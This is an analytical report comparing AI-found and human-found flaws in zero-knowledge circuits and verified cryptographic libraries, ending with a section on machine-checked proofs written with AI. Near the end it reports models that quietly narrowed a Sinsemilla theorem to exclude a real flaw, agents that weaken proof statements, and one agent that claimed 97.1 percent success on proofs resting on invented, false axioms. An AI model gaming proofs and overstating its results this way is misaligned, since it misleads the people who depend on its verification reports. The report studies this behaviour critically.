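| Zcash Orchard | Circuit | Copies of a value not tied to the original | Critical | Four years | Full attack on a private network |
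| stwo-cairo | Proof system | Value missing from the challenge hash | Critical | Days | Forged proof |
| OpenVM pairing library | Integration | Prover's hint not fully checked | Critical | – | Demonstration and manual check |
| Halo2 hash component | Circuit | Part of the output left free for empty input | Medium | – | Demonstration |
| Halo2 multiplication component | Circuit | Supplied number not tied to the digits used | Low | – | Demonstration |
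| CIRCL equality proof | Proof system | Prover could set the security level | Low | – | Manual check |
| CIRCL equality proof | Proof system | Minus sign dropped before hashing | Low | – | Demonstration |

Other public AI-found flaws don't fit this comparison. The nine remaining bugs in CIRCL and bron-crypto are in encryption, signature, hashing and arithmetic code. Least Authority confirmed 13 issues in Orchard and Halo2, but its summary lists their severities but not their causes. Google Research used Gemini to find a bug in a cryptography paper about a type of succinct proof, but the bug was in the theory, not in code.

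Three of the seven AI-found flaws are in circuits, compared with 70 percent of the human-found ones. The difference could easily be chance. If 70 percent of all AI-found flaws were in circuits, a random sample of seven would contain three or fewer circuit flaws about one time in eight. The sample also isn't random, because five of the seven come from zkSecurity and partly reflect which projects that firm chose to scan.

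The causes are more informative, because all seven resemble mistakes that people have reported for years. In each case, the code accepted a value that a dishonest party could choose, without properly checking or constraining it. The Orchard flaw, which GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Orchard package* (2026) describes as a missing copy constraint, belongs with the values that developers assigned but never constrained. The stwo-cairo flaw is the same kind of omission that a person found in Solana's program a year earlier. None of the seven is a design flaw, but at the survey's rate of 4 in 99, one wouldn't expect any in such a small sample.

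Severities are hard to compare because the survey left out minor audit findings. Least Authority, however, counted every issue it confirmed in its AI-assisted audit of five Zcash repositories. It rated none as critical, 6 as high, 17 as medium, 12 as low and 12 as informational. Human audit reports also contain many minor findings, so these numbers don't show that AI-found flaws are milder.

How AI auditors judge severity could still matter. According to Chaliasos and Pham, their auditor underrated a missing check in CIRCL's combined signatures because the scheme leaves that check to the caller, even though the auditor had correctly named the well-known attack that the omission allows. Many of the human-found circuit flaws come from checks left to a caller, so an AI auditor that routinely excused such omissions would underrate a common source of serious flaws. A single example doesn't establish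 that any auditor does this routinely.

Chaliasos and Pham also noticed that the models tended to list true observations without working out how they might combine into a more serious attack. One CIRCL report presented two independent arithmetic errors as a single finding, although either could corrupt a signature alone.

The two records differ most clearly in how people confirmed the flaws. At least six of the seven AI-found flaws came with a working demonstration, but Chaliasos and colleagues warn that many of the human-found ones have none, which leaves some doubt about whether anyone could exploit them. This difference probably reflects reporting habits more than the flaws themselves. Clients will often accept an experienced auditor's written explanation, whereas maintainers have good reason to distrust a model's unproven claim, and agents can produce demonstrations with little effort.

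People still made the final judgment that the Orchard flaw was real. Blockhead's *Zcash founder discloses critical Orchard forgery flaw fixed by emergency hard fork* (2026) reports that three Zcash engineers confirmed it within hours of receiving the report.

### An audit that credits its AI scanner

Published reports on audits done jointly by people and models rarely state which of them noticed each flaw. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026), which covers the review of Orchard and Halo2 after the emergency fix, is an exception. It lists four findings and states that zkao, the firm's AI scanner, flagged two of them.

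| Finding | Part of the code | Severity | Credited to zkao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing an empty message leaves part of the result free | Circuit component | Medium | Yes |
| Multiplication doesn't tie its result to the number supplied | Circuit component | Low | Yes |
| No ready-made way to check that an encrypted payment note matches the approved one | Wallet tooling | Low | No |
| Low-level verifier accepts extra bytes after a proof | Proof-checking code | Informational | No |

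None of the four affected the security of the deployed Orchard protocol. Orchard never hashes an empty message, and where it uses this kind of multiplication, the prover may choose the number freely. The wallet flaw could lead a user to approve a payment that the recipient can't decrypt, but it doesn't let anyone break the network's rules.

zkao flagged the most severe of the four findings, and both of its findings were in circuits. The other two were in the more conventional code around them. This is the opposite of what one might expect if models were good at ordinary code and poor at circuits, but four findings are far too few to settle the question. "Flagged" also doesn't mean "found first", since the consultants may have noticed the same weaknesses themselves. They also spent much of their week on the Lean proof, which left them less time to look for flaws.

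Apparently, no one has published a case in which a person found a serious flaw in high-assurance cryptographic code after an AI auditor had given it a clean report. The closest public examples are the two findings not credited to zkao. The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that they are rare, because someone would have to publish the clean report as well as the flaw, and firms that sell AI audits have little reason to publicize their misses. In most public examples where an AI auditor missed a serious flaw, a later AI auditor found it, as happened with Orchard and OpenVM.

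zkSecurity's *Bringing Aleo and Leo into zkao* links the scanner to a finding in another published audit report, on HumanityLink. zkao found that some authorisation checks were missing and wrote a demonstration. This shows that the scanner can find such a flaw, but the human auditors may have found it first.

Kolozyan and colleagues recommend recording where AI-assisted results came from and how people reviewed them. If firms also recorded who or what first noticed each finding, and published what their scanners missed, researchers could properly compare AI-found and human-found flaws.

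### Whether people had missed the flaws

A flaw found by an AI auditor counts as one that people missed only if it is known to have been in the version they reviewed and in code within their scope.

It is easy to conclude wrongly that an audit missed a flaw. In Axiom's account of the stwo-cairo flaw, Sun first wrote that the flaw had survived zkSecurity's audit, then corrected this because a code reorganisation had introduced the flaw about eleven months after the audited version.

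With the correction, the case is no longer evidence that AI auditors outperform expert human auditors, because the specialist firm never had a chance to find the flaw it was originally said to have missed. The case still suggests that an AI auditor can catch flaws that everyday code review misses, since StarkWare's developers presumably reviewed the reorganised code.

Orchard is a stronger case, though less clear-cut than claims of four years of expert scrutiny suggest. *Audits and Historical Issues*, a guide for contributors to the Orchard code, lists four audits from 2021 and 2022. According to the guide, Trail of Bits reviewed the Halo2 package that contained the flaw, and QEDIT reviewed the Orchard circuit that relied on it. The guide lists the same scope for NCC Group as for Trail of Bits, which doesn't match the NCC Group report discussed earlier, so its descriptions may not be fully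 reliable. If Trail of Bits did review the Halo2 package, and the version it read already lacked the constraint, then at least one team of specialists missed the flaw.

The guide also lists five kinds of problem that recurred in these audits, including missing range checks and secrets that could leak through timing. The list doesn't include a missing link between copies of the same value. The auditors may have been concentrating on other risks, but we can't tell from a list of recurring problems.

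For the OpenVM and CIRCL flaws, zkSecurity doesn't say whether any human auditor had reviewed the affected code.

People already knew about some of the flaws that AI auditors found. Cloudflare marked the report of CIRCL's encryption bug as a duplicate, meaning someone else had already reported it, with or without AI. Two of Least Authority's highest-impact findings matched private advisories that Zcash's developers were already addressing. zkSecurity says duplicate reports are becoming more common in bug bounty programmes, as independent participants keep finding the same bugs that models can find.

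AI auditors are not the only ones to find flaws that earlier reviewers missed. The conventional testing tool Arguzz found the RISC Zero bug that several audits had missed. In November 2024, zkSecurity found a flaw in the live Aleo network that could have let someone create tokens without proper checks. The firm says Aleo fixed it quickly and detected no exploitation.

### Effort, targets and publicity

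Human and AI audits also differ in how much effort goes into them and where. The consultants who reviewed Orchard had so little time that they concentrated on the riskiest areas rather than attempting uniform coverage. By contrast, zkSecurity scanned OpenVM repeatedly before zkao found the pairing flaw. A human expert who reviewed the library that many times might have found it too. Few clients would pay for that, so cheap repetition is an advantage of AI auditors, though it is separate from any ability to recognise flaws that people can't.

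Experts also choose which code the models examine, as Hornby did with Orchard. QuillAudits, an audit firm, reports that the model found the flaw when directed at the multiplication component but missed it in most broader runs. QuillAudits wasn't involved in the discovery, so its account deserves some caution. If it is accurate, choosing the right component was a large part of finding the flaw.

The stwo-cairo flaw is the best counterexample, because Axiom's prompt didn't point to any component, although its staff still chose the project.

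The results also depend on the model. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 found five of the first six CIRCL bugs, while GPT-5.3 found one and mostly confirmed the others. When zkSecurity repeated the scan a few weeks later with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the roles essentially reversed. Both models have since had several successors, so the flaws in the table may be a poor guide to what current AI auditors would find.

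Finally, people mostly publish successes. zkSecurity scanned more than 200 projects and has so far written about three of them in its series on AI-found bugs. Human audits have a similar bias, since clients can keep unflattering reports private, but human auditors have published far more reports that show ordinary results. Attackers rarely explain how they found a flaw. Kolozyan and colleagues mention a recent theft of about $2.1 million from Aztec Connect, a discontinued service, but one can't tell from the theft alone whether a model helped.

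### What practitioners think

The public record is thin, so the views of people who use these tools every day are useful additional evidence. Kolozyan and colleagues contacted 200 practitioners, mainly through personal channels, and 48 responded, of whom 36 were developers and researchers and 12 were auditors. Two-thirds of the developers and researchers had at least three years of experience with zero-knowledge proofs, compared with a third of the auditors.

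Most respondents already used language models interactively, including 85 percent of developers and 83 percent of auditors. But manual code review remained the dominant way of working, and 79 percent of developers and 83 percent of auditors reported doing it. Respondents rated models most useful for checking demonstrations and for ordinary application code, and trusted them much less to reason about circuits and proof systems.

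The researchers also asked which kinds of flaw are hard to find by hand, and which ones existing tools, including language models, cover adequately.

| Kind of flaw | Hard to find by hand | Adequately covered by tools |
|---|---|---|
| Under-constrained circuits | 72% | 70% |
| Proof-system flaws | 60% | 15% |
| Circuit doesn't match the intended logic | 53% | 30% |
| Arithmetic errors | 44% | 78% |
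| Errors in challenge hashing | 44% | 25% |
| Misuse of cryptographic building blocks | 33% | 12% |
| Integration with the rest of the system | 26% | 5% |

Models can still be unreliable in everyday use, even though the most serious AI-found flaws include one in a circuit and one in a proof system's challenge hashing. The survey found weak trust in models, but most respondents were probably thinking of general coding assistants, while Hornby and Axiom had built specialised systems. The AI auditors' successes show what a model can do with expert support, and the survey is better evidence of what a typical developer gets from one.

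Despite their doubts, over 80 percent of both groups expected AI auditing to outperform 75 percent of security researchers within three years. The auditors' figure is weak evidence because the survey included only 12 auditors. If 10 of the 12 agreed, the 95 percent interval would run from about 55 to 95 percent, even if they were a random sample. People who chose to answer a survey about security tools may also be more enthusiastic about such tools than their colleagues.

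Even if AI auditors fulfil the forecast, they could still be worse than the people who audit high-assurance code now. Few specialists can audit a proof system, and those who can are probably well inside the top quarter of security researchers on this kind of code.

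## Flaws found in formally verified cryptographic libraries

A "formally verified" cryptographic library can still contain a good deal of code that no proof covers. Developers usually prove the parts where subtle mistakes are likely, such as the arithmetic inside an encryption algorithm. Applications call that arithmetic through a wrapper that checks the inputs, and the arithmetic may rely on short routines written for one type of processor. Unless the wrapper and these routines also have proofs, they are part of the trusted computing base, the code that users have to take on trust.

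*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines what happens when users can't locate the line between proved and unproved code, which it calls the verification boundary. The paper reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two Rust libraries from the Paris company Cryspen (CE Labs in some sources). Libcrux includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the post-quantum standards for agreeing on a secret key and for signing. Hpke-rs implements HPKE, a standard way to encrypt data to someone's public key.

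### Where the thirteen flaws lay

Some of libcrux comes from HACL*, an older verified library. For newer algorithms, Cryspen's developers write Rust code, and a tool called hax translates it into F*, a language for writing proofs. F* passes most steps of a proof to an automated solver. A developer can also tell F* to "admit" a module, which is useful while a proof is unfinished but means that F* accepts the module's claims without checking them.

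*Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026), written at Symbolic Software, where Kobeissi works, reports that the build file for ML-DSA lists 27 modules for verification, mainly arithmetic and encoding, and admits the rest without proof. The admitted code includes the top level, which generates keys, signs messages and verifies signatures.

The table sorts the thirteen flaws by where they lay.

| Flaw | Location | Effect on running software |
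|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 fallback for some Arm processors passed wrong arguments | Unverified code | Wrong keys and signatures |
| Byte order differed between versions of ML-KEM | Unverified code | Decryption failures in Signal |
| hpke-rs didn't reject an all-zero shared secret | Unverified code | An attacker could force predictable keys |
| hpke-rs message counter could wrap to zero | Unverified code | Exposed and forgeable messages after 4.3 billion encryptions |
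| ECDSA accepted two forms of each signature | Unverified code | Anyone could turn a valid signature into another valid one |
| Ed25519 key generation had an extra step | Unverified code | Keys lost 5 of 256 bits of randomness |
| AES-GCM wrapper mishandled an error | Unverified code | A malformed message crashed the program |
| ML-DSA verifier used a limit about twice too large | Unverified code | Accepted signatures that other software rejects |
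| ML-DSA verifier checked the wrong counter | Unverified code | Crashes or acceptance of malformed signatures |
| ML-KEM decompression used a wrong constant | Specification | None |
| ML-KEM encryption lacked a conversion step | Specification | None |
| ML-KEM lemma put 12-bit numbers in one bit | Proof the build didn't check | None |
| ML-DSA multiplication was defined as squaring | Definition behind unproved axioms | None |

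All nine flaws in unverified code could affect users, while the other four left the running code correct. The AES-GCM flaw shows that a proof of the core may help little. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) explains that the verified routine correctly returned an error for a bad message, but the unverified wrapper turned the error into a crash. Somebody had commented out the correct error handling.

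Some of the nine were mild. In ML-DSA, for example, the verifier must reject signatures that contain numbers above a limit, which is 130,994 for the smallest version of the scheme. libcrux used 262,066 instead. The signature format can't hold a number above 131,072, so the faulty check never rejected anything, but the only invalid numbers it let through were between 130,994 and 131,072. A dishonest signer could have made a signature that libcrux accepted and other software refused.

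Nothing in the published accounts suggests that AI found any of the thirteen flaws. Kobeissi describes eleven as new, and Symbolic Software's posts present eleven as its own. The other two are the SHA-3 flaw and the byte-order bug. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported the SHA-3 flaw in November 2025, when the same seed gave different keys on two machines. Symbolic Software says in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* that three of its finds took "one fork and a careful read". Kobeissi could have used a model without mentioning it, but there is no basis for counting these flaws as found by AI.

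### The byte-order bug in Signal's ratchet

The messaging app Signal announced a post-quantum ratchet in October 2025. A ratchet keeps mixing fresh secrets into a conversation's keys, so that someone who steals one key can't read everything that follows. Signal's version gets those secrets from Cryspen's implementation of ML-KEM.

In ML-KEM, the sender normally uses the recipient's public key to produce a ciphertext and a shared secret in one step. Signal's *The ML-KEM Braid Protocol* splits this into two steps, because the sender can calculate the first part of the ciphertext before it has the whole public key. Cryspen says in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* that it wrote a new interface for this at Signal's request. It describes its ML-KEM implementation as formally verified and therefore providing "a high degree of assurance".

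Between the two steps, the program has to store its unfinished work as a string of bytes. ML-KEM works with numbers from 0 to 3,328, and a number above 255 needs at least two bytes. The number 258, for instance, is 1 × 256 + 2, so a program can store it as the bytes 1, 2 or 2, 1. Either order works if the code that reads the bytes uses the same one. Otherwise, it reads 258 as 2 × 256 + 1, or 513.

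Libcrux has several backends, which are versions of the same algorithm for different processors. Kobeissi calls the flaw a "cross-backend endianness bug" (endianness means byte order), so presumably one backend stored numbers in a different byte order from the one another backend used. The second step would then have calculated with the wrong numbers, even if the verified arithmetic was correct. The two phones would have ended up with different secrets, and messages would have failed to decrypt.

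Signal's developers had also written annotations for F* in their own code. In Signal's *spqr-syft 0.85.3-beta.5*, a published copy of the ratchet code, the annotations for the first step specify that the stored intermediate result is 2,080 bytes long and the shared secret 32 bytes. These length requirements don't catch bytes in the wrong order. The same file has a test that runs every step and compares the two secrets, but it can pass despite a wrong byte order if a single backend does all the reading and writing.

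OpenSSH had a different byte-order mistake earlier, in the conversion functions around verified code taken from libcrux. openSUSE distributes a 2024 patch that corrects it.

### A wrong constant in the specification

ML-KEM makes its ciphertexts smaller by rounding each number between 0 and 3,328 to a value that fits in a few bits. To scale a four-bit value back up, the receiver multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 16 and rounds to the nearest whole number.

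Computers usually round a division by adding half the divisor and then discarding the remainder. Here the divisor is 16, so the right amount to add is 8, and a compressed 1 should become (3,329 + 8) / 16, which rounds down to 208. Libcrux's specification added 1,664 instead, which turned a compressed 1 into 312 and a compressed 0 into 104 instead of 0. 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down. 3,329 is the divisor used in compression, and adding 1,664 was correct in the function just above.

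The specification was wrong on every input for four of the five compression settings, not all five as Symbolic Software says. With 11 bits, the divisor is 2,048, and the wrong constant changes the result for only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

The Rust code used the right constant, so the specification error didn't put users at risk. But because the code and the specification disagreed, no one can have completed a proof that they matched, and running the proof would have exposed the error. Cryspen's build accepted the relevant module without checking its proofs, although the project's status table listed the module as fully verified. The other specification error, a missing conversion between two ways of writing a polynomial, went unnoticed for the same reason.

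The false lemma about 12-bit numbers did come with a written proof, but the solver never checked it. The lemma claims that numbers from 0 to 4,095 fit in a single bit, and was apparently copied from a neighbouring lemma about one-bit numbers. Its module was on a list of slow ones that the build skips by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated job that enabled them.

The multiplication error is harder to assess. To reason about instructions on Intel processors, the proofs use a function that should multiply x by y but is defined to multiply x by itself. The solver doesn't have access to that definition. It uses axioms, statements accepted without proof, that describe ordinary multiplication. Symbolic Software concludes that the solver would accept incorrect code. I would not go that far, because proofs that use only the axioms would still match what the processor does. The danger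 is that the axioms contradict the definition, so a proof that used both could establish anything, including false statements.

### Cryspen's reply and the record of HACL*

A week after Symbolic Software's first post, Cryspen's chief research scientist replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that libcrux's guarantees extend only to its verified modules. Users also have to trust hax, F*, the Rust compiler, the system libraries and all the unverified code. Bhargavan took the blame for the SHA-3 fallback, which had never run on the modern Arm machines used for testing, and added, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code".

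The reply's main evidence is HACL*, which Bhargavan also helped to build. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified F* code, from which tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Firefox and Linux use some of the generated code. The compiler also adds 1,800 lines of unproven supporting C code, called stubs. From 2017 to 2026, the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the stubs, such as incorrect handling of byte order on machines that the project didn't test.

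The stubs are about 1.3 percent as large as the generated code, yet they caused more of the known bugs than the specifications did. Bhargavan isn't neutral and doesn't give a full list of bugs, but nine years of use in widely reviewed software is decent evidence that the proofs removed most of the mistakes they were meant to remove.

Symbolic Software responded to the claim about verified code by citing the two specification errors and the false lemma, and added the multiplication error a week later. It also pointed out that Bhargavan never mentioned hpke-rs in the reply, although it contained two of the more serious flaws.

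### What the code settles

The flaws are hardly in dispute. Cryspen merged fixes for both ML-DSA verifier flaws in March 2026, crediting the discoverer, and anyone can check the wrong constant with a calculator. The quoted build files also show that the automated checks skipped the slow modules, although Bhargavan wrote that every change must "reverify all the code" before it is merged.

None of the thirteen flaws counts as a bug in "verified code" if the phrase means only the Rust code in modules with finished proofs, but four do if it also covers the specifications and proofs. Bhargavan's own account of HACL* counts specification errors among the project's bugs, which favours the broader reading. A later flaw might count even under the narrower one. RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) describes an error in code for Intel-type processors that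 could make the ML-DSA verifier accept an invalid signature under a maliciously generated key. Cryspen has fixed the error, but the advisory doesn't mention whether a proof covered that function.

Whether Cryspen misled its users is also a matter of judgment. Cryspen's *libcrux 0.0.4* carries the tagline "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library". Further down the same page, Cryspen explains that a "verified" badge means "most (or all)" of a component's default code, that wrappers around HACL* may have no proof, and that the library is a pre-release. A careful reader would have known to ask questions, but the status table did not show that the build skipped a proof marked as complete.

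The two sides also disagree about severity. Symbolic Software says the wrong counter in ML-DSA could help someone forge signatures. RustSec's *Panic in Signature Hint Decoding During Verification* (2026) rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10, but only because it can crash a program. Cryspen first rated the hpke-rs counter flaw medium severity. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post strongly on Kobeissi's side, Cryspen's later advisories used the critical and high ratings that Kobeissi had proposed.

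The rest of the dispute is about conduct and doesn't affect whether the bugs are real. Symbolic Software says in *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked its account and then applied the fixes without credit. Cryspen called the disclosures irresponsible. GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), a copy of Cryspen's February advisory, credits Kobeissi as the first to report two of the issues, though Cryspen edited the advisory later that month and may have added the credit then. Valsorda, quoted in Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports*, thought Kobeissi's handling was neither in good faith nor proportional.

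### AI-found flaws in Amazon's libraries

AI did find flaws in Amazon's cryptographic code. Rogers, in *Using AISLE to Find Vulnerabilities in Amazon's Crypto Stack*, reports 13 issues that the security company AISLE found with its AI analyzer. Eight were in AWS-LC, Amazon's general cryptographic library, parts of which have machine-checked proofs. The other five were in s2n-tls, which handles encrypted internet connections. Amazon has fixed all 13 and says that none affected its cloud services.

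| Library | Part of the code | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| AWS-LC | Checking messages with several signers | Only the last signer's certificate chain was checked |
| AWS-LC | AES-CCM decryption | Timing could reveal a secret authentication tag |
| AWS-LC | Hashed Diffie–Hellman keys | Output length not set, so a write could overrun |
| AWS-LC | HKDF key derivation | Division by zero with some hash functions |
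| AWS-LC | Key encapsulation | Connected to a function for a different data type |
| AWS-LC | DSA key generation | Memory freed twice after an error |
| AWS-LC | Looking up key types by name | Read one byte too far |
| AWS-LC | Decrypting stored private keys | Size checked only after reserving memory |
| s2n-tls | Rust code for Amazon's key service | Length in bytes treated as number of items |
| s2n-tls | QUIC connections | Old message header used again |
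| s2n-tls | Diffie–Hellman on servers | No limit on the length of a client's key |
| s2n-tls | Rust memory allocation | Alignment weaker than C code expects |
| s2n-tls | Rust fingerprint builder | Pointer could outlive its data |

Amazon treated the first two and the length error in the Rust code for its key service as vulnerabilities, and the other ten as ordinary bugs. While fixing them, it found another vulnerability itself.

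There is no public evidence that any of the 13 issues were in a routine Amazon had formally verified. Rogers gives the file and function for each issue but doesn't compare them with Amazon's proofs, so some could have been. Their locations make this seem unlikely for most of them. Three are in Rust code that connects s2n-tls to other software, and several others are in error handling, parsing or the general-purpose interface that passes requests to an algorithm. libcrux's wrappers failed in similar places.

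Two of the issues show why even a list of verified functions wouldn't fully answer the question. The HKDF error appeared only with unusual hash functions that report an output size of zero. A proof of HKDF for an ordinary hash function could be correct without covering that case. The AES-CCM code gave the right answer, but its running time depended on how much of the tag matched. A proof that a function returns the right answer doesn't cover its running time unless the specification does.

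Kobeissi compared libcrux with AWS's verified code and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed significantly in how they documented the boundary between verified and unverified code, ran their proofs automatically, and told users what the proofs covered.

### Where to point an AI auditor

An AI auditor is probably most useful for checking code that the proofs don't cover. The nine flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs that could affect users were in such code, and most of HACL*'s bugs seem to have been too. AISLE's analyzer also did well on this kind of code. The proofs can help the auditor by reducing how much code it has to search. Circom-auditor found a larger share of known bugs in isolated circuits than in whole codebases. If the same holds for Rust and C, models should do better on 1,800 lines of stubs than on all of HACL*.

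The specification is the next place to look, because a proof checker can't check whether it matches the published standard, but a model can read both. Symbolic Software says that a careful comparison with the standard would have revealed both ML-DSA verifier flaws, and it would also have revealed the wrong rounding constant. In Anthropic's tests on ordinary software, code review found nearly twice as many bugs when the model had the rule the code had to follow. The ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards supply many such rules.

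Some checks don't need an AI model. A short script can list every admitted module and every axiom without a proof, and running the slow proofs should have exposed the false lemma. Developers can also run the same inputs through several backends or libraries and compare the results. bshastry, whose cross-checks of ML-KEM libraries include libcrux, reports about 181 million runs without a disagreement, but warns that this doesn't mean the code is correct. It makes sense to run these checks first and give the AI auditor the resulting list of unproved parts.

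An AI auditor is probably least useful for rereading code that already has a finished proof, except to check properties the proof leaves out, such as timing. The tools behind the proof deserve more attention. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) introduces a follow-up paper on hax, because a proof about the F* translation gives little assurance about the Rust code if the translation is wrong.

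No one seems to have measured how well AI auditors find errors in specifications, axioms or translation tools. The four proof-side errors in libcrux would make a small first test, although newer models' training data may include descriptions of them.

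## Machine-checked proofs written with AI

A developer who receives a clean audit report must trust the auditor's ability to find flaws. A machine-checked proof requires less trust, because a proof checker confirms every step no matter who or what wrote it. If AI auditors could supply such proofs, their detection rates would matter much less. Models can already write long proofs about real cryptographic code, but people still have to confirm that each theorem states the right property and describes the code that runs. The attempts to verify Zcash's Orchard circuit in Lean show how easy it is to get either wrong.

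### A true theorem about an unsound circuit

*Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*, a blog post online by May 4, 2026, describes six Lean projects that cover Orchard from its elliptic curves up to its circuit components. Some of the work is demanding, such as proving that the two 77-digit numbers behind the curves are prime, using a chain of 28 smaller primes for each. The projects contain no "sorry", the placeholder that lets a Lean user skip a proof. The post doesn't mention AI, so there is no basis for calling the proofs AI-written.

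One theorem, variableBaseMul_eq_smul, shows that a step-by-step method for multiplying a curve point by a number gives the right product. On May 29, an AI auditor found that Orchard's circuit for the same operation was unsound.

Both facts can be true because the theorem is about the method. The method writes the multiplier in binary and works through the digits, doubling a running total each time and adding the base when the digit is 1. (Orchard's circuit uses a variant that adds or subtracts at every step.) Numbers modulo 17 can stand in for curve points, as in the earlier example, where the address was 12, the real base 3 and the right key 4. The table applies the method to the wrong key 5, which is 101 in binary.

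| Step | Real base, 3 | Substituted base, 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the base | 3 | 16 |
| Digit 0: double | 6 | 15 |
| Digit 1: double and add the base | 15 | 12 |

Both columns are correct multiplications, since 5 × 3 = 15 and 5 × 16 = 80, which is 12 modulo 17. The theorem covers every base, so it holds in both. Orchard's circuit mistakenly didn't force the prover to use the real base, so a dishonest prover could match the address with the wrong key. A proof that the method multiplies correctly can't reveal this mistake.

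The Lean model probably could not represent the mistake. A mathematical function receives its base once and uses it throughout, while the circuit keeps a separate copy in each row and needs constraints to keep the copies equal. The projects discuss such constraints but assume as an axiom that the proof system enforces them. Even a proof of that axiom would cover only the constraints that the developers had remembered to include. No tool linked the Lean files to the Rust code, although the post calls its multiplication results "circuit-to-specification equivalence theorems".

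Two other theorems in the projects are easy to misread in the same way. The post presents one, nullifier_uniqueness, as the formal proof that nobody can double-spend. It shows that if two notes have the same nullifier under the same key, they have the same note commitment (the value that identifies a note on the blockchain). That rules out two different notes sharing a nullifier, which would make one of them unspendable. But double-spending involves one note with two nullifiers, which the theorem doesn't rule out. The theorem also assumes a single key, and the Orchard flaw let the prover use a different one.

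The other theorem is about balance. An Orchard transaction hides each amount v in a commitment of the form v·V + r·R, where V and R are fixed points and r is a random number. Adding commitments adds the amounts inside them. If the amounts in a transaction cancel out, so do the V terms, and a signature shows that only a multiple of R remains. The algebra is correct, but an attacker who spends the same note twice produces two transactions that each balance. Preventing counterfeiting requires both balanced transactions and a circuit that allows each note to be spent only once.

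The post lists its axioms. Some are unremarkable, such as the exact number of points on the curve, which Zcash's developers have calculated but nobody had proved in Lean. An axiom called collision resistance looks more dangerous. Orchard records notes in a tree where each parent is a hash of its two children, and the post uses this axiom to prove that equal parents have equal children. But a parent is no bigger than one child, so there are more possible pairs of children than possible parents, and some different pairs must share a parent. Collision resistance normally means that nobody can find such pairs in practice. If the axiom is that no such pairs exist, as the theorem seems to require, it is false, and Lean can prove anything from a false axiom. The multiplication theorem is in a different project and isn't affected.

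### zkSecurity's proof of the whole circuit

During its June 2026 audit, zkSecurity tried to prove something much closer to what Zcash needed. Its Lean model, built with the Clean framework, covers Orchard's entire Action circuit, including every component it calls. The soundness theorem applies to any witness that satisfies the constraints, including a dishonest prover's. The theorem could therefore not have been proved for a faithful model of the old, broken circuit, because a witness with a substituted base would be a counterexample. The proof of the repaired circuit contains no "sorry" and assumes one axiom, the number of points on the curve. zkSecurity also proved completeness.

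However, no tool checked that the Lean circuit matches the Rust one. zkSecurity's staff and language models translated the Rust circuit into Lean by hand. The models had strong instructions to follow the source, but the firm acknowledges that it could accidentally have verified a different circuit.

Halo2 also arranges values in a table of rows and columns, whereas Clean uses a plain list of values and constraints, so zkSecurity settled for an approximate translation. Some common Halo2 mistakes depend on the table, including two that zkSecurity lists as recurring hazards. A Halo2 constraint applies only on rows where the developer switches it on, so a loop that stops one row early can leave a value unconstrained. Code may also refer to a value by its position and get the position wrong by one. A translator focused on what the component should do could easily leave such a mistake out of the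 Lean version.

A mechanical export avoids most of this risk. Nethermind's *formal verification of halo2 circuits in lean* describes a tool that runs the code that builds a circuit, records what the code assigns, and prints the result as a Lean model. If the Rust code doesn't tie two values together, the Lean model shouldn't either. Nethermind still had to modify the code slightly, replacing ordinary numbers with symbols. The exported circuits are also harder to work with because extraction flattens them into equations and loses the original program's structure, according to Kolozyan and colleagues. They report that one of Nethermind's verification attempts uncovered a critical bug in the blockchain project Scroll's Halo2 circuit for the hash function Keccak.

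zkSecurity believes that its process would have exposed any soundness gap in the full circuit "with very high probability". That would be convincing if translation errors were random, since a random error is unlikely to repair a flaw that happens to be in the original. But a model that has to finish a proof has a reason to depart from the source exactly where the source is broken. In one component, the models did something very similar.

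### The excluded empty message

Orchard uses a hash function called Sinsemilla, which cuts a message into 10-bit chunks and starts from a fixed curve point, Q. For each chunk, it doubles the running total and adds a point that depends on the chunk. The hash of an empty message should therefore be Q.

In the Halo2 component, the constraints that determine the result's second coordinate apply only when the message has at least one chunk, so the prover can choose that coordinate if the message is empty. zkSecurity demonstrated this by making the component return −Q instead of the correct answer, Q.

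A theorem that the component is sound for every message is therefore false. The models wrote a version that required a message of length n + 1, where n is zero or more. This guaranteed at least one chunk, which made the theorem true, and Lean accepted the proof. The models had avoided a real flaw without reporting it, though zkao flagged it separately.

Leaving out the empty message did not weaken the proof of the Action circuit. Wherever that circuit uses the hash component, the larger proof must show that the message is not empty, and Orchard never hashes an empty one. The risk is that a developer will trust the component because it is called "verified" and reuse it elsewhere, where the message might be empty. An exclusion in the top-level theorem would be more serious, because no larger proof would have to show that the excluded case never arises. zkSecurity's staff reviewed the top-level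 specification and helped to write it, but people had not reviewed all the lower-level specifications.

The proof also doesn't cover all of Halo2. The library includes components for the hash function SHA-256 that Orchard doesn't use and that, according to zkSecurity, have known and serious soundness problems.

### Other proofs that reported too much success

Models have made similar changes in other projects. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) finds that AI agents tend to weaken the statements they have to prove, or add unsound assumptions, if that gets the proof accepted. The agents in its case studies could handle substantial proofs once experts had made the necessary connections explicit, but people had to audit the translation of informal mathematics into formal statements.

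*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) gives a more alarming example. An agent reported success on 97.1 percent of the conditions it had to prove for a whole cryptographic library. Human auditors found 11 "proofs" that depended on axioms the agent had invented, and all but one of those axioms were false for some inputs. Five other proofs worked for their own targets but broke proofs in neighbouring modules, which the agent hadn't noticed. The researchers then added automatic checks, which they call gates, to block common mistakes.

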